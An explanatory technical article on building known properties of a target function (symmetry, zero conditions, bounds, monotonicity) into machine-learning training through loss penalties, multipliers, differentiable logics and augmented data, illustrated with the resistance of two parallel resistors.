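# Teaching learned models known properties of a function through loss terms and counterexamples

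## What can be known about a function before it is learned?

In machine learning, a program often has to reproduce an unknown function, called the target function f, from examples of its inputs and outputs. The inputs might be the resistances of two components in a circuit, and the output the resistance of the pair. Each training example pairs an input x with a measured output y, called its label. The learning method starts with a candidate function g, then repeatedly compares it with the examples and changes it. The usual measure of disagreement is the squared error, the average of (g(x) − y)² over all the training examples.

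A small squared error means only that g agrees with f at the inputs in the examples. The user wants agreement at every input that might come up, but computing the error over all those inputs requires already having f.

Neural networks and symbolic regression both recur in this subject. A neural network has a fixed structure with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them in small steps that lower the error. Symbolic regression searches for a formula. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2025) describes the traditional version, in which a genetic algorithm evolves a population of expressions to fit the data well and stay reasonably simple. This is a form of genetic programming, which keeps the best formulas, mutates them and recombines their parts. In some more recent systems, language models propose the formulas. *Evaluating Large Language Models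 in Scientific Discovery* (2025) compared several language models with PySR, a widely used evolutionary program.

### Why examples leave many candidates standing

Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples. Suppose g passes exactly through two data points, at inputs a and b. Then g(x) + c(x − a)(x − b) also passes through them for every number c, and at any other input these functions can differ by any amount. More data points add more factors to the product, but the argument still holds. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo likewise note that a complex enough formula can fit any data set arbitrarily well. Symbolic regression programs therefore penalize complexity, which helps less when data are scarce.

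*Logic Guided Genetic Algorithms* (Ashok, Scott and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which Eureqa, a commercial symbolic regression program, recovered the gas law n = PV/RT from 15 random data points. With six points, it returned a long expression that begins 206 + 3.41V + 1230 cos(V). The constant term alone would make a physicist suspicious, because the amount of gas should be zero when the pressure or the volume is zero.

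Noise makes matters worse because a wrong formula can fit the data better than the true one. In *Symbolic Regression Driven by Training Data and Prior Knowledge*, Kubalík, Derner and Babuška (2020) ran an ordinary symbolic regression method 50 times, each time on ten noisy measurements of two resistors in parallel. None of the 50 results stayed within a small tolerance of the true law over a grid of 40,000 points, the standard they set for an acceptable result. Yet the median squared error on the training data was 0.0036, while the true law, tested on similar noisy samples, typically scored between 0.11 and 0.15. Searching further for a lower training error would therefore not have helped.

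### What counts as a known property

The person fitting a function f usually knows something about it that is not in the data. Abu-Mostafa, in *A Method for Learning from Hints* (1992), calls such a fact a hint and defines it as a set of functions that contains f. For instance, the hint "f is symmetric" is the set of all symmetric functions. A fact qualifies as a hint if it provides a "litmus test" that f passes and that can be applied to other functions. Later authors use the terms auxiliary truths or prior constraints, and "known property" covers all of these.

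Knowing two properties means that f lies in the overlap of two sets of functions. Adding another true property can shrink the overlap but never exclude f. A candidate outside the overlap is certainly wrong, but one inside it may also be wrong. Abu-Mostafa treats the training examples as another hint, the set of functions with the correct values at those inputs. This describes data and prior knowledge in the same way.

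Ashok and colleagues add two criteria for practical use. A user must be able to know the property without knowing the formula, and it must be possible to check a candidate against the property without labelled data. For example, one can test whether g(2, 3) equals g(3, 2) by evaluating g twice, without knowing f(2, 3). Because the check needs no new measurements, it takes a little computation rather than laboratory time.

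### The main kinds of property

The properties in the table below account for most of those in the literature.

| Property | Formula | Physical example |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry under swapping | f(x1, x2) = f(x2, x1) | The gravitational force between two masses |
| Even function | f(−x) = f(x) | The energy of a spring stretched or compressed by x |
| Odd function | f(−x) = −f(x) | The restoring force of a spring, F = −kx |
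| Zero condition | f(x1, x2) = 0 if x1 = 0 or x2 = 0 | The electric force when one of two bodies has no charge |
| Sign rule | f(x) > 0, or f(x) < 0, throughout a region | Repulsion between like charges |
| Range | a ≤ f(x) ≤ b | The share of light that a surface reflects, between 0 and 1 |
| Monotonicity | if x < x′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′) | Gravitational force grows with either mass |

Coulomb's law has several of these properties. The force between charges q1 and q2 at a distance r is F = k q1 q2 / r², where a positive F means repulsion. Like charges repel and opposite charges attract, so F is positive exactly when q1 and q2 have the same sign. A person could learn this rule by playing with charged balloons. It does not depend on the exponent of r, so it would also hold for a force that fell off as 1/r or 1/r³.

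Some symmetries change the output in a known way rather than leaving it unchanged. In Snell's law of refraction, swapping the two angles inverts the ratio sin(i)/sin(r), a property Ashok and colleagues use in the form f(x1, x2) = 1/f(x2, x1). Monotonicity restricts the sign of a function's rate of change. Properties can also hold in only one region. For example, Kubalík and colleagues specified that the magnetic force on an iron ball near a coil is an odd function, positive on one side of the coil and negative on the other, that decreases close to the coil and increases further out.

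The methods that use these properties depend most on how much each property reveals about a single output. A zero condition fixes the output, so it supplies a correct label at every input it covers without any measurement. Swapping symmetry and oddness relate outputs to each other, so with one exception they yield a label only after another output has been measured. For example, once f(2, 3) has been measured, symmetry gives f(3, 2). The exception is that an odd function must satisfy f(0) = −f(0), so f(0) = 0. Ranges and sign rules only bound the output. If a candidate predicts a mass of −4 kilograms, the bound shows that the prediction is wrong but does not determine the correct value. Monotonicity relates two outputs by an inequality, so a measurement at one input only bounds the output at another.

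The software in Błądek and Krawiec (2022), *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression With Formal Constraints*, distinguishes two kinds of test. A complete test consists of an input and its correct output. An incomplete test has only an input, and the software checks whether the candidate's output satisfies the constraints.

### Two resistors in parallel

One small function serves as a running example. An ohmic resistor obeys V = IR, as OpenStax's *10.2 Resistors in Series and Parallel* recalls: voltage equals current times resistance. Two resistors r1 and r2 in parallel share the same voltage V, and their currents V/r1 and V/r2 add up. Dividing the voltage by the total current gives the combined resistance:

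R(r1, r2) = r1 r2 / (r1 + r2)

Resistors of 2 and 3 ohms in parallel have a combined resistance R of 1.2 ohms. Someone who had never seen the derivation of the formula could still work out several properties of R. Exchanging the resistors makes no electrical difference, so R is symmetric. A resistor of zero ohms is a short circuit and the current bypasses the other one, so R = 0 if either input is zero. Ashok and colleagues start from these two facts. Kubalík and colleagues, following earlier work by Błądek and Krawiec, use symmetry and two other properties. R is never larger than either input, because a second path can only make it easier for current to flow, and two equal resistors give half the resistance of one, so R(r, r) = r/2.

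Here is how some wrong candidates fare against these facts.

| Candidate | Symmetric | Zero condition | No larger than either input | R(r, r) = r/2 | Value at (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 + r2 | yes | no | no | no | 5 |
| r1 r2 | yes | yes | no | no | 6 |
| 0 | yes | yes | yes | no | 0 |
| half the smaller input | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1 |

The zero condition rules out r1 + r2, which a simple genetic algorithm produced for Ashok and colleagues after four generations. The constant function 0 and the product r1 r2 satisfy both symmetry and the zero condition. The two further facts rule them out, but half the smaller input still satisfies every known property, so only data can reject it. A single exact measurement, R(2, 3) = 1.2, eliminates all four candidates, but r1 r2 / 5 would still agree with the measurement, the symmetry and the zero condition. Known properties therefore narrow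 the choice without settling it. The experiment of Kubalík and colleagues supports this. When they added their three constraints to the ten noisy points, the better of their two methods reached an acceptable model in 16 of 50 runs, compared with none without the constraints, and no run recovered the exact formula.

The facts also overlap. Resistance cannot be negative, so if R is no larger than either input, it must be zero when either input is zero. The zero condition adds nothing for a user who already enforces both bounds at every input, though it may be easier to check.

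A known property needs a stated domain as well as a formula. When r1 and r2 are both zero, the formula for R gives 0/0, which is undefined, although the physical answer is zero. A program that tests the zero condition by evaluating formulas at (0, 0) would therefore reject the correct law. One can either define R(0, 0) = 0, which agrees with nearby values because R lies between zero and the smaller input, or leave the point out. Kubalík and colleagues drew their resistances from 0.0001 to 20 ohms, so the problem did not arise.

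### Where the facts come from

Experiments on textbook laws make such facts look easier to find than they are. Ashok and colleagues list properties for 16 physics formulas, and most of them are things a user could plausibly know. One, however, is that a certain bell-shaped curve takes the value 0.1591549, or 1/(2π), at zero. A careful measurement might reveal this value, but it seems more likely to have come from the formula itself. Błądek and Krawiec acknowledge that properties are easy to deduce from a known formula, and that the interesting case is the one where nobody has the formula.

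The most obvious sources of known properties are theory and expert knowledge. A physicist can argue from the circuit diagram that swapping two parallel resistors leaves the total resistance unchanged, and marketing analysts commonly assume that more advertising does not reduce sales. Experiments can test a symmetry directly, for example by swapping two components and measuring again. Existing data can also suggest a pattern, although noise obscures it. Błądek and Krawiec add the scientific method, in which a researcher hypothesizes a property and tries to refute it.

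A property can also be required of the model g without being true of f. A bank may need a credit score that rises with income so that it can explain its decisions, and an engineer may need a controller whose output stays within the hardware's limits. If f lacks the required property, it lies outside the set and Abu-Mostafa's definition no longer applies.

We can know useful facts about a function without knowing its formula. Błądek and Krawiec wrote three rules for a dataset of 209 computer processors, where the task is to predict a performance score from six characteristics. Under these rules, the score is never negative, and it does not fall when the cycle time gets shorter or the cache gets larger. Such rules are plausible but not proven, which is probably normal outside physics.

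### From hints to language models

The idea of teaching such facts to a general learning method goes back to Abu-Mostafa's *Learning from hints in neural networks* (1990), which dealt with invariances, where two different inputs must give the same output. The 1992 paper extended the scheme to odd functions, monotonicity and ranges, and turned each hint into an error that training could reduce alongside the error on the data. By the 1995 review *Hints*, Abu-Mostafa had applied the scheme to forecasting exchange rates. Sill and Abu-Mostafa's *Monotonicity Hints* (1996) tried monotonicity on two real-world problems, one of them credit card applications.

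A second line of work began in program synthesis, where the task is to write a program that meets a formal specification. In *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming*, Krawiec, Błądek and Swan (2017) evolved programs starting with no training examples. When the task was to find the larger of two integers, the method had only the specification that the output be at least as large as each input and equal to one of them. A solver for logical formulas with arithmetic (an SMT solver) checked promising programs and, if one was faulty, returned an input on which it failed. The method then added that counterexample to the tests for the next generation. Błądek and Krawiec applied the method to symbolic regression in 2019, with parallel resistors among the test problems.

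The two lines of research came together in 2020. Joseph Scott, Maysum Panju and Vijay Ganesh had combined an SMT solver with an oracle, which supplies true outputs on request, in a method they called logic guided machine learning. Ashok and colleagues, a group that included all three, then dropped the solver and the oracle. They used known properties in the loss and to generate new training points, and checked those properties by evaluating formulas.

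In all of this work, people supplied the facts. *Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest properties from a description of the problem. For the growth of *E. coli*, one suggestion was that growth must be zero when there are no bacteria. Human experts filter the suggestions against the data, and the model then turns the remaining ones into a checking program. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (October 2026), a person still supplies the domain knowledge, in ordinary language, and a language model translates it into logical constraints using a list of variables that the researchers provide.

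## How does a known property become a term in the loss, and how much should it count?

Training adjusts a candidate g to lower a number called the loss. When training uses only data, the loss is the squared error. To also teach g a known property, we add a penalty to the loss. The penalty grows with the violation, which measures how far g breaks the property at a given input. The penalty weight sets how much the penalty counts relative to the squared error.

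### Violation formulas

Most of the formulas follow from the definition of the property. If swapping two inputs should not change the output, then g(x1, x2) − g(x2, x1) should be zero, and squaring the difference makes errors in either direction count equally. The error measures Abu-Mostafa proposed in 1992 have this form, and Kubalík and colleagues follow the same pattern for equations and inequalities in general.

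| Property | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Symmetry under swapping | (g(x1, x2) − g(x2, x1))² |
| Odd function | (g(x) + g(−x))² |
| Zero condition | g(x)², at inputs where f(x) = 0 |
| Sign rule, f(x) ≥ 0 | max(0, −g(x))² |
| Range, a ≤ f(x) ≤ b | max(0, a − g(x))² + max(0, g(x) − b)² |
| Monotonicity, f(x) ≤ f(x′) when x < x′ | max(0, g(x) − g(x′))² |

Here max(0, u) equals u if u is positive and 0 otherwise, so the penalties for sign rules, ranges and monotonicity are one-sided. Suppose the output must not be negative. If g(x) = −4, the penalty is 16 and its slope with respect to the output is −8, so training raises the output. If g(x) = 3, the penalty and its slope are both zero, so the rule has no effect and the data alone determine the value.

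Suppose a model proposes r1 + r2 as the resistance R of two parallel resistors. This formula has no symmetry penalty, because r1 + r2 = r2 + r1. But R can't be larger than either input, and at (2, 3) the formula gives 5 ohms, which exceeds the inputs by 3 and 2 ohms and adds 3² + 2² = 13 to the loss. At (4, 4), R should be 2 ohms by the rule R(r, r) = r/2, but the formula gives 8, and the error of 6 ohms adds 6² = 36.

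Abu-Mostafa's minimum requirement for any such formula is that a perfect candidate must have zero penalty. This requirement is easy to break by accident when enforcing a strict rule such as f(x) > 0. The one-sided square for f(x) ≥ 0 cannot enforce the strict rule, since an output of exactly 0 has no penalty. Adding a margin, as in max(0, 1 − g(x))², penalizes that output but also penalizes correct outputs between 0 and 1. For example, two 1-ohm resistors in parallel have a combined resistance of 0.5 ohms, so the true law would have a penalty of 0.25 there, and training would push candidates away from it.

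When the measurements are noisy, the data error can count against the true function. In the resistor experiment of Kubalík and colleagues, the true law did not fit the noisy data exactly, but it satisfied all three constraints. Because those constraints were true properties of the law, their penalties were the only part of the assessment that could not count against it.

### The full loss and where its inputs come from

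With N training examples and several known properties, the loss is

L(g) = (1/N) Σ (g(xₙ) − yₙ)² + w₁P₁(g) + w₂P₂(g) + …

Each P is the average penalty for one property, and each w is its penalty weight. Abu-Mostafa defines P as the expected value of the penalty over some distribution of inputs. A program can rarely compute this value exactly, so it generates a finite set of inputs and averages the penalty over them. These inputs are called virtual examples, and they need no labels here.

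Someone still has to choose the distribution, and published methods differ. To stay close to the data, Sill and Abu-Mostafa fitted a Gaussian distribution to the training inputs, drew a point from it, and made a second point by shifting one variable by a random amount between 0 and 1. The penalty applied if the output moved the wrong way between the two. They generated 500 such pairs for each variable, or 3,000 for the credit card problem, alongside 550 real cases. Kubalík and colleagues instead drew points uniformly from the whole input space, starting with 60 for the resistor problem and adding new random ones during the search. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, let the user set a lower and an upper bound on every input for each rule. The resulting box can surround a single training example or cover a region that contains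 no data.

The choice of points matters because a penalty directly constrains g only at those points. Points drawn near the data miss the regions without measurements, where a known property is most useful. Uniform sampling covers those regions, but the points become sparse as the number of inputs grows. Some properties also concern sets too small for random sampling to reach. A point drawn uniformly from a square of resistances has essentially no chance of landing exactly on r1 = 0 or r1 = r2, so the program must deliberately place points on the edges and the diagonal.

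In the 1996 credit experiment, penalizing monotonicity violations on generated pairs also reduced them on new pairs, where the average penalty fell from 0.0051 for an ordinary network to 0.00002. The error rate on unseen applicants fell from 24.6% to 21.8%. Stopping training early, a standard defense against fitting noise, lowered it only to 23.4%.

### Averages, worst violations and scale

The candidate r1 + r2 violates the zero condition because it returns r1 when r2 is zero. The violation is 12 ohms at (12, 0) and 800 ohms at (800, 0). The squares are 144 and 640,000, so the second point accounts for 99.98% of the average penalty. The data error is tiny in comparison. At (2, 3) the candidate is wrong by 3.8 ohms, a squared error of 14.4. With a penalty weight of 1, training would respond almost entirely to the point at 800 ohms, even though the candidate makes the same mistake at both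 points.

Dividing the violation by a natural scale removes this effect. The ratio g(r1, 0)/r1 is 1 at both points, so the two points count equally. A common alternative is to rescale the output as a whole, as Sill and Abu-Mostafa did when they normalized a medical variable to a variance of 1. That makes it easier to reuse a weight on another problem, but it leaves the ratio of 800 to 12 unchanged. Kubalík and colleagues added the violations of all their constraints without normalizing them, and warn that one constraint can therefore dominate the others.

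An average can also hide a serious violation. If g breaks a rule by 10 only at one input in a thousand, the average squared violation is just 0.1, and a random sample of 60 points misses the faulty region 94% of the time. The alternative is to penalize the largest violation, whose square here is 100. Ashok and colleagues use a worst-case penalty in their genetic algorithm, and the 2025 framework of Flinkow and colleagues takes the maximum over the box attached to each rule.

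For neural networks, the usual way to search for the largest violation is projected gradient descent. It starts from a point in the box, repeatedly steps in the direction that increases the violation, and returns to the nearest point of the box whenever a step leaves it. The search can miss the true maximum, and it is slow. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019) reported in *DL2* that each training pass over the data took roughly ten times as long with such a search, compared with twice as long when they checked rules only on the training examples.

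Taking the maximum makes the scale problem worse, because the point at 800 ohms then accounts for the whole penalty instead of 99.98% of it. Each training step also then responds to only one input per box. A worst-case penalty therefore suits a rule that must hold everywhere and whose violations are on a common scale. For a rule of thumb about credit applicants, an average seems better, since a few odd cases should not determine the fit.

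### What a finite weight does

Suppose that one of the resistors is a short circuit, so the correct output is 0, but a noisy measurement reads 1 ohm. Let g be the candidate's output at that input. The loss is

(g − 1)² + w g²

Setting its derivative, 2(g − 1) + 2wg, to zero gives g = 1/(1 + w). With w = 1, g is 0.5, halfway between the measurement and the value the property requires. With w = 9 it is 0.1, and with w = 99 it is 0.01. No finite weight brings the violation to zero. If the measurement had been 0, every weight would have given the correct answer, so the bias comes from the disagreement between the data and the property. That disagreement can arise because the data are noisy, the property is false, or the model is too inflexible to fit both.

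A very large weight can also slow training. In plain gradient descent, each step changes g by the slope of the loss times a step size, and for this loss the steps diverge unless the step size is below 1/(1 + w). Raising w from 1 to 999 lowers that limit from 0.5 to 0.001. The same step size usually applies to every parameter, so the parts of the model that the penalty does not affect learn slowly too.

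If the violation is not squared, a finite weight can eliminate it. The loss (g − 1)² + w|g| has its minimum at g = 1 − w/2 for weights below 2, and at exactly 0 for weights of 2 or more. The drawback is that the penalty has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from −w to w, so training with a fixed step size tends to jitter around the solution instead of settling on it.

Sill and Abu-Mostafa derive the weight w from Bayesian statistics. They assume that the probability of a function, before seeing any data, falls off exponentially with its average monotonicity penalty P, as e^(−λP), where λ measures how firmly one believes in the property. If the measurements have Gaussian noise with variance σ², the most probable function minimizes the mean squared error plus wP, where w = 2σ²λ/N and N is the number of measurements. The weight should therefore grow with the noise and shrink as data accumulate.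 This formula does not help much in practice, because few people can state their λ. Sill and Abu-Mostafa set it to 5,000, a value they chose "somewhat arbitrarily" and did not try to optimize.

How sensitive results are to the weight can depend on the form of the penalty. In *Semantic Objective Functions*, Mendez-Lucero, Bojorquez Gallardo and Belle (2025) trained image classifiers with five different penalties for breaking the rule that each image belongs to exactly one class, using weights from 1 down to 0.0001. With three of the penalties, accuracy never fell below 94%, while the other two were more sensitive to the weight. The benefit was modest, at about one percentage point.

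Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, raise a more serious objection to fixed weights. It applies to losses that add a multiple of the constrained quantity itself, whether or not that quantity breaks its limit. For example, suppose the task is to minimize cos x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below some limit ε. The solution is where sin x equals ε, but no weight c gives it, because the weighted sum cos x + c sin x always has its minimum at one end of the interval. For c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit, and for c above 1 it is at 0, where sin x is far below the limit and cos x is larger than necessary.

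Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties that apply only to the violation, as all those in the table do. A one-sided square of sin x − ε approaches the right answer as its weight grows. But their point about how much work tuning takes still applies, because a weight has no meaning on its own and testing one takes a full training run. In one of their examples, searching for a weight that would set half of a network's parameters to zero took seven runs.

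### Schedules and multipliers

Abu-Mostafa's method weights each property by how often training works on it. A property with twice the weight gets twice as many virtual examples. In a fixed schedule, the user chooses these frequencies in advance. Simple rotation processes one batch of training examples, then one batch for each property, and starts again. Weighted rotation returns more often to properties that are more important or harder to learn.

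An adaptive schedule selects what to train on as training proceeds. The simplest version selects whichever property currently has the largest average penalty, treating the data error as another penalty. For r1 + r2, it would keep selecting the zero condition because the point at 800 ohms makes that penalty so large. To compensate for such differences in numerical range, Abu-Mostafa also describes a version that multiplies each penalty by a constant. Neither version removes the bias of a finite weight. For the noisy short-circuit measurement, always training on the larger error leads to g = 0.5, where the two errors are equal.

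Adaptive minimization, the most elaborate of these schedules, treats penalties only as a means of reducing the real error, the distance between g and f. It estimates that error several times, each time leaving out one source of information. Suppose the estimate is 5 without the data, 4 without symmetry and 1 without the zero condition. The estimate is lowest without the zero condition, so the candidate's failures on that condition account for most of the estimated error, and training works on it next. Unlike comparing the penalties one by one, this method takes account of overlap between properties. Abu-Mostafa kept the idea in the 1995 review *Hints*. However, the error is hard to estimate, and the 1992 paper gives no general formula for doing so.

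Optimization theory offers a way to remove the bias altogether. A Lagrange multiplier is an adjustable number μ that multiplies the violation itself instead of its square. The augmented Lagrangian method uses both, so the loss for the short-circuit measurement becomes

(g − 1)² + μg + w g²

It starts with μ = 0, finds the g that minimizes this loss, adds 2wg to μ, and repeats. With w = 9, g is 0.1 after the first round, 0.01 after the second and 0.001 after the third, while μ rises to 1.8, 1.98 and 1.998. The multiplier μ is approaching 2, the value that cancels the slope of the data error at g = 0, so the violation shrinks toward zero while w stays at 9. Methods that gradually tighten the penalty by raising w alone reach zero violation only as w grows without limit.

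For a neural network, finding the exact minimum in every round would take too long, so Ramirez and colleagues alternate small steps on the network's parameters with small steps on the multipliers. An inequality's multiplier rises while the network violates the inequality and falls, though never below zero, while the network satisfies it with a margin. They tested this on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of that target, although a finer search might have found one that did. With multipliers, 15 of 20 step sizes came that close. Accuracy was 84% with multipliers, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target, and each run with multipliers took about 5% longer.

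Multipliers can make training oscillate, and damping the oscillation adds more settings to choose. Ramirez and colleagues note that one common form of damping is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method. They add that multipliers can help diagnose a problem, since one that keeps growing often means that the model cannot satisfy the constraint.

When a property must hold at many inputs and training keeps drawing new ones, a separate multiplier for each input is impractical. A single multiplier can be applied to the average squared penalty instead, but that average should be required to stay within a small tolerance rather than to equal zero. If it had to equal zero, the loss for the short-circuit measurement would be (g − 1)² + μg², which is the same as the original penalty, and μ would have to rise forever. If g² is required to be at most 0.0001, the method settles at g = 0.01 and μ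 = 99. The user only has to state the tolerance, which has a physical meaning, and training finds the weight.

### Two scores instead of one

Genetic programming keeps many candidates, so it can put off choosing a weight. Kubalík and colleagues give every formula two scores, the mean squared error on the data and the mean squared violation on the generated points. One formula dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Suppose the only measurement is R(2, 3) = 1.2, and the properties are symmetry, the upper bound and R(r, r) = r/2. The candidate "half the smaller input" has a data error of 0.04 and no violation, so it dominates the constant 0, which has a data error of 1.44 and breaks the third property. The formula r1 r2/5 fits the measurement exactly but breaks two of the properties, so neither it nor "half the smaller input" dominates the other. The search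 would keep both and go on improving them.

The search also worked better when the two scores guided every stage, including the choice of coefficients. Each formula is a sum of simpler expressions, each multiplied by a coefficient, and the standard method fits the coefficients to the data alone. With that method, the search found an acceptable resistor model in 8 of 50 runs. It found one in 16 runs when it instead adjusted the coefficients at random and accepted only changes that dominated the previous values. On the magnetic force problem, the standard method succeeded in 15 runs and random adjustment in 27, while a search without constraints succeeded in none.

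These results support using the constraints, but they do not show that two scores work better than one well-chosen weight, because no search with a single weighted loss was run for comparison. A run counted as successful if any formula in its final set was close enough to the known law, but a user who didn't know the law would still have to pick one. The formula with the lowest violation can be useless. For example, one formula for the magnet satisfies every constraint perfectly but fits the data badly. The second score also still weights the constraints implicitly, because it adds up all their violations.

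### Statements with "and", "or" and "if"

Some knowledge takes the form of a logical statement, such as "if both charges are positive, the force is repulsive". A differentiable logic is a set of rules for translating such statements into losses that training can reduce. DL2, a system that Fischer and colleagues published in 2019, has short rules and is a standard point of comparison.

| Statement | Loss in DL2 |
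|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(a − b, 0) |
| A and B | loss of A + loss of B |
| A or B | loss of A × loss of B |
| not (a ≤ b) | loss of b < a |
| if A then B | loss of "not A, or B" |

A sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero, and a product is zero if any of them is. The total loss is therefore zero exactly when the statement is true. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) explains that DL2 has no separate rule for "if" and rewrites it with "or". Fischer and colleagues used DL2 to teach an image classifier that the total probability of a group of classes, such as those showing people, should be close to either 0 or 1. The share of test images that obeyed the rule rose from 75% to 91%, and accuracy rose from 45.2% to 47.4%.

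A loss can be zero wherever the property holds and still push training in the wrong direction elsewhere. If "close" in the rule about groups means within 0.05, the loss for a probability p between 0.05 and 0.95 is (p − 0.05)(0.95 − p), and its slope is 1 − 2p. The slope is zero at p = 0.5, where the prediction is least certain. On either side, the loss pushes p toward the nearer limit even when that is the wrong one, so only the data can correct a p that starts on the wrong side. Abu-Mostafa's 1992 penalty for functions whose output is always 0 or 1, g(1 − g), has the same form and the same slope.

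The translation of "if" has a different weakness. For Coulomb's law, "if q1q2 > 0, then F ≥ 0" becomes max(q1q2, 0) × max(−F, 0). If the candidate predicts F = −3, the loss is 12 when both charges are 2 but only 0.03 when both are 0.1, so the same wrong prediction counts 400 times less for no physical reason. When the condition concerns only the inputs, as here, it is better to generate inputs that meet it and use max(−F, 0) alone as the loss. Fischer and colleagues do this for conditions that define simple regions, and the boxes in the 2025 framework serve the same purpose. When the condition concerns another output of the model, this is impossible, and training can lower the loss by making the condition false. For example, a network that should raise an alarm whenever it detects a fire could satisfy the rule by detecting fewer fires.

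Even "and" has no ideal translation into a loss. If the losses for the two parts are added, stating the same fact twice doubles its weight, which happens easily when known properties overlap. Taking the larger loss avoids this, but then only the part with the worse violation gets a gradient. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that no translation can have three desirable features at once: repeating a statement changes nothing, grouping makes no difference, and an improvement in either part always improves the total.

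Fuzzy logic, an older family of translations, gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020) built a general learning system on it in *Logic Tensor Networks*, but had to add remedies for gradients that vanish or explode. Fischer and colleagues give a simple example of a vanishing gradient. One fuzzy translation of "x0 and x1 both equal 1" is max(x0 + x1 − 1, 0). At (0.2, 0.2) its gradient is zero, so training cannot move from there, even though the statement is false.

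Capucci and colleagues propose a compromise, and Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, tested it. For losses a and b, "and" becomes

(1/p) log(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

This is a smooth version of the maximum. If a = 3 and b = 2, then with p = 1 the larger loss receives 73% of the gradient and the smaller 27%, while with p = 5 the larger receives more than 99%. Repeating a statement once adds at most (log 2)/p to the loss. The logic also drops the one-sided cut-off at zero, so a rule that holds by a margin has a negative loss instead of zero.

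Dropping the cut-off matters most for the search for violations. If the loss is flat wherever a rule holds, a search that starts from such a point has no gradient to follow. In one test, a classifier had to keep its score for the correct digit above a threshold under small changes to the image. This rule contains no "and" or "or", so DL2 and the new logic differ only in the cut-off. A formal verifier confirmed the rule for 24% of the tested images when the network was trained with DL2, and for 93% when it was trained with the new logic. Gradient-based attacks had found no violation in either network. Flinkow and colleagues describe these experiments as purely demonstrative because the networks and datasets were small. On a harder rule about dice, even the new logic reached only 15%.

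All of these tests used classifiers, for which a wider margin is usually desirable. For a model fitting a physical law, though, a negative loss would break Abu-Mostafa's requirement. The loss for the rule R ≤ r1 would become g − r1, which keeps falling as g falls, so at (2, 3) an output of 0 would have a lower loss than the correct 1.2. We could avoid that bias by using the uncut difference to search for violations and the one-sided penalty to train on them.

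## How does a known property become training data?

A user can also teach a model a known property without changing the loss, by adding points to the training data. This method, called data augmentation, works with any program that accepts a table of inputs and labels, including commercial software whose loss the user cannot edit. But each added point needs a label, and some properties do not determine it.

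### Points with labels and points without

Here is what several known properties of R, the combined resistance of two parallel resistors, can add to the data.

| Known property of R | Measurement needed | New point |
|---|---|---|
| Zero condition | none | (5, 0), label 0 |
| Equal resistors, R(r, r) = r/2 | none | (4, 4), label 2 |
| Symmetry | R(2, 3) = 1.2 | (3, 2), label 1.2 |
| Change of units, R(kr1, kr2) = k R(r1, r2) | R(2, 3) = 1.2 | (20, 30), label 12 |
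| R is no larger than either input | none | (5, 8), no label, but any output above 5 is wrong |

The rule about units holds because stating the resistances in milliohms instead of ohms multiplies all three numbers by 1,000.

The zero condition and the rule for equal resistors only give points on the edges or the diagonal of the input space. Symmetry can give points elsewhere, but at most one per measurement. A measurement at (3, 3) gives no new point because it is its own mirror image. *Machines That Learn from Hints* (Abu-Mostafa, *Scientific American*, 1995) describes the same effect with faces, where mirroring a face seen at an angle gives a new view but mirroring a frontal view adds little.

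Inventing a label harms training when the property only bounds the output. For example, the output at (5, 8) must lie between 0 and 5 ohms, and its true value is 3.08. If the user chose the middle of that range, 2.5, as the label, training would teach the model an error of about 0.6 ohms. It is better to leave the point as an unlabelled virtual example.

A symmetry can be taught through added examples or through a penalty. *Financial Applications of Learning from Hints* (Abu-Mostafa, 1994) uses an odd function as its example. If the data contain the label 1 at x, the user can add a "duplicate example" with the label −1 at −x, and ordinary software will learn from it. The user can instead apply the oddness penalty at any x, measured or not. The penalty tests only whether two outputs are consistent, so the inputs need not be realistic. The *Scientific American* article suggests that a tree-recognition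 program could learn from pictures of chairs or faces that an object's position in the picture does not matter.

Abu-Mostafa tried this on exchange rates, where real data are scarce because old prices soon stop being relevant. The networks traded the US dollar against four currencies, using the closing prices of the previous 21 days. The known property was a symmetry: if a pattern in the dollar's price against the mark predicts that the dollar will rise, the same pattern in the mark's price against the dollar should predict that the mark will rise. After training on 500 days of data, the networks were tested on the next 253 days. Those trained without the symmetry earned about 5% a year after transaction costs, and those trained with it earned about 10%. Abu-Mostafa also trained networks on the symmetry's inputs with random target outputs. Their returns were close to those of the networks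 trained without the symmetry, so the gain did not come merely from training on more points.

### The penalty inside mirrored data

Copying a label and penalizing an asymmetry are closely related. Suppose we have a measurement y at x = (r1, r2), and we add the mirror image x′ = (r2, r1) with the same label. Let a = g(x) and b = g(x′) be the candidate's outputs. The average squared error over the two points is

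½(a − y)² + ½(b − y)² = ((a + b)/2 − y)² + ((a − b)/2)²

We can check this by writing m for the average of a and b, and d for half their difference, so that a = m + d and b = m − d. When we expand the squares on the left, the cross terms 2d(m − y) and −2d(m − y) cancel, leaving (m − y)² + d².

The term ((a − b)/2)² is the symmetry penalty (g(r1, r2) − g(r2, r1))² with a weight of 1/4. If the label at (2, 3) is 1.2 and the candidate returns 1.5 there and 0.9 at (3, 2), the average squared error over the two points is 0.09. The two outputs average 1.2, so all of the error comes from the asymmetry.

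The user cannot raise this weight by adding more copies of the mirrored point. If the mirrored point has a share q of the total weight and the original has the rest, the penalty weight is q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4.

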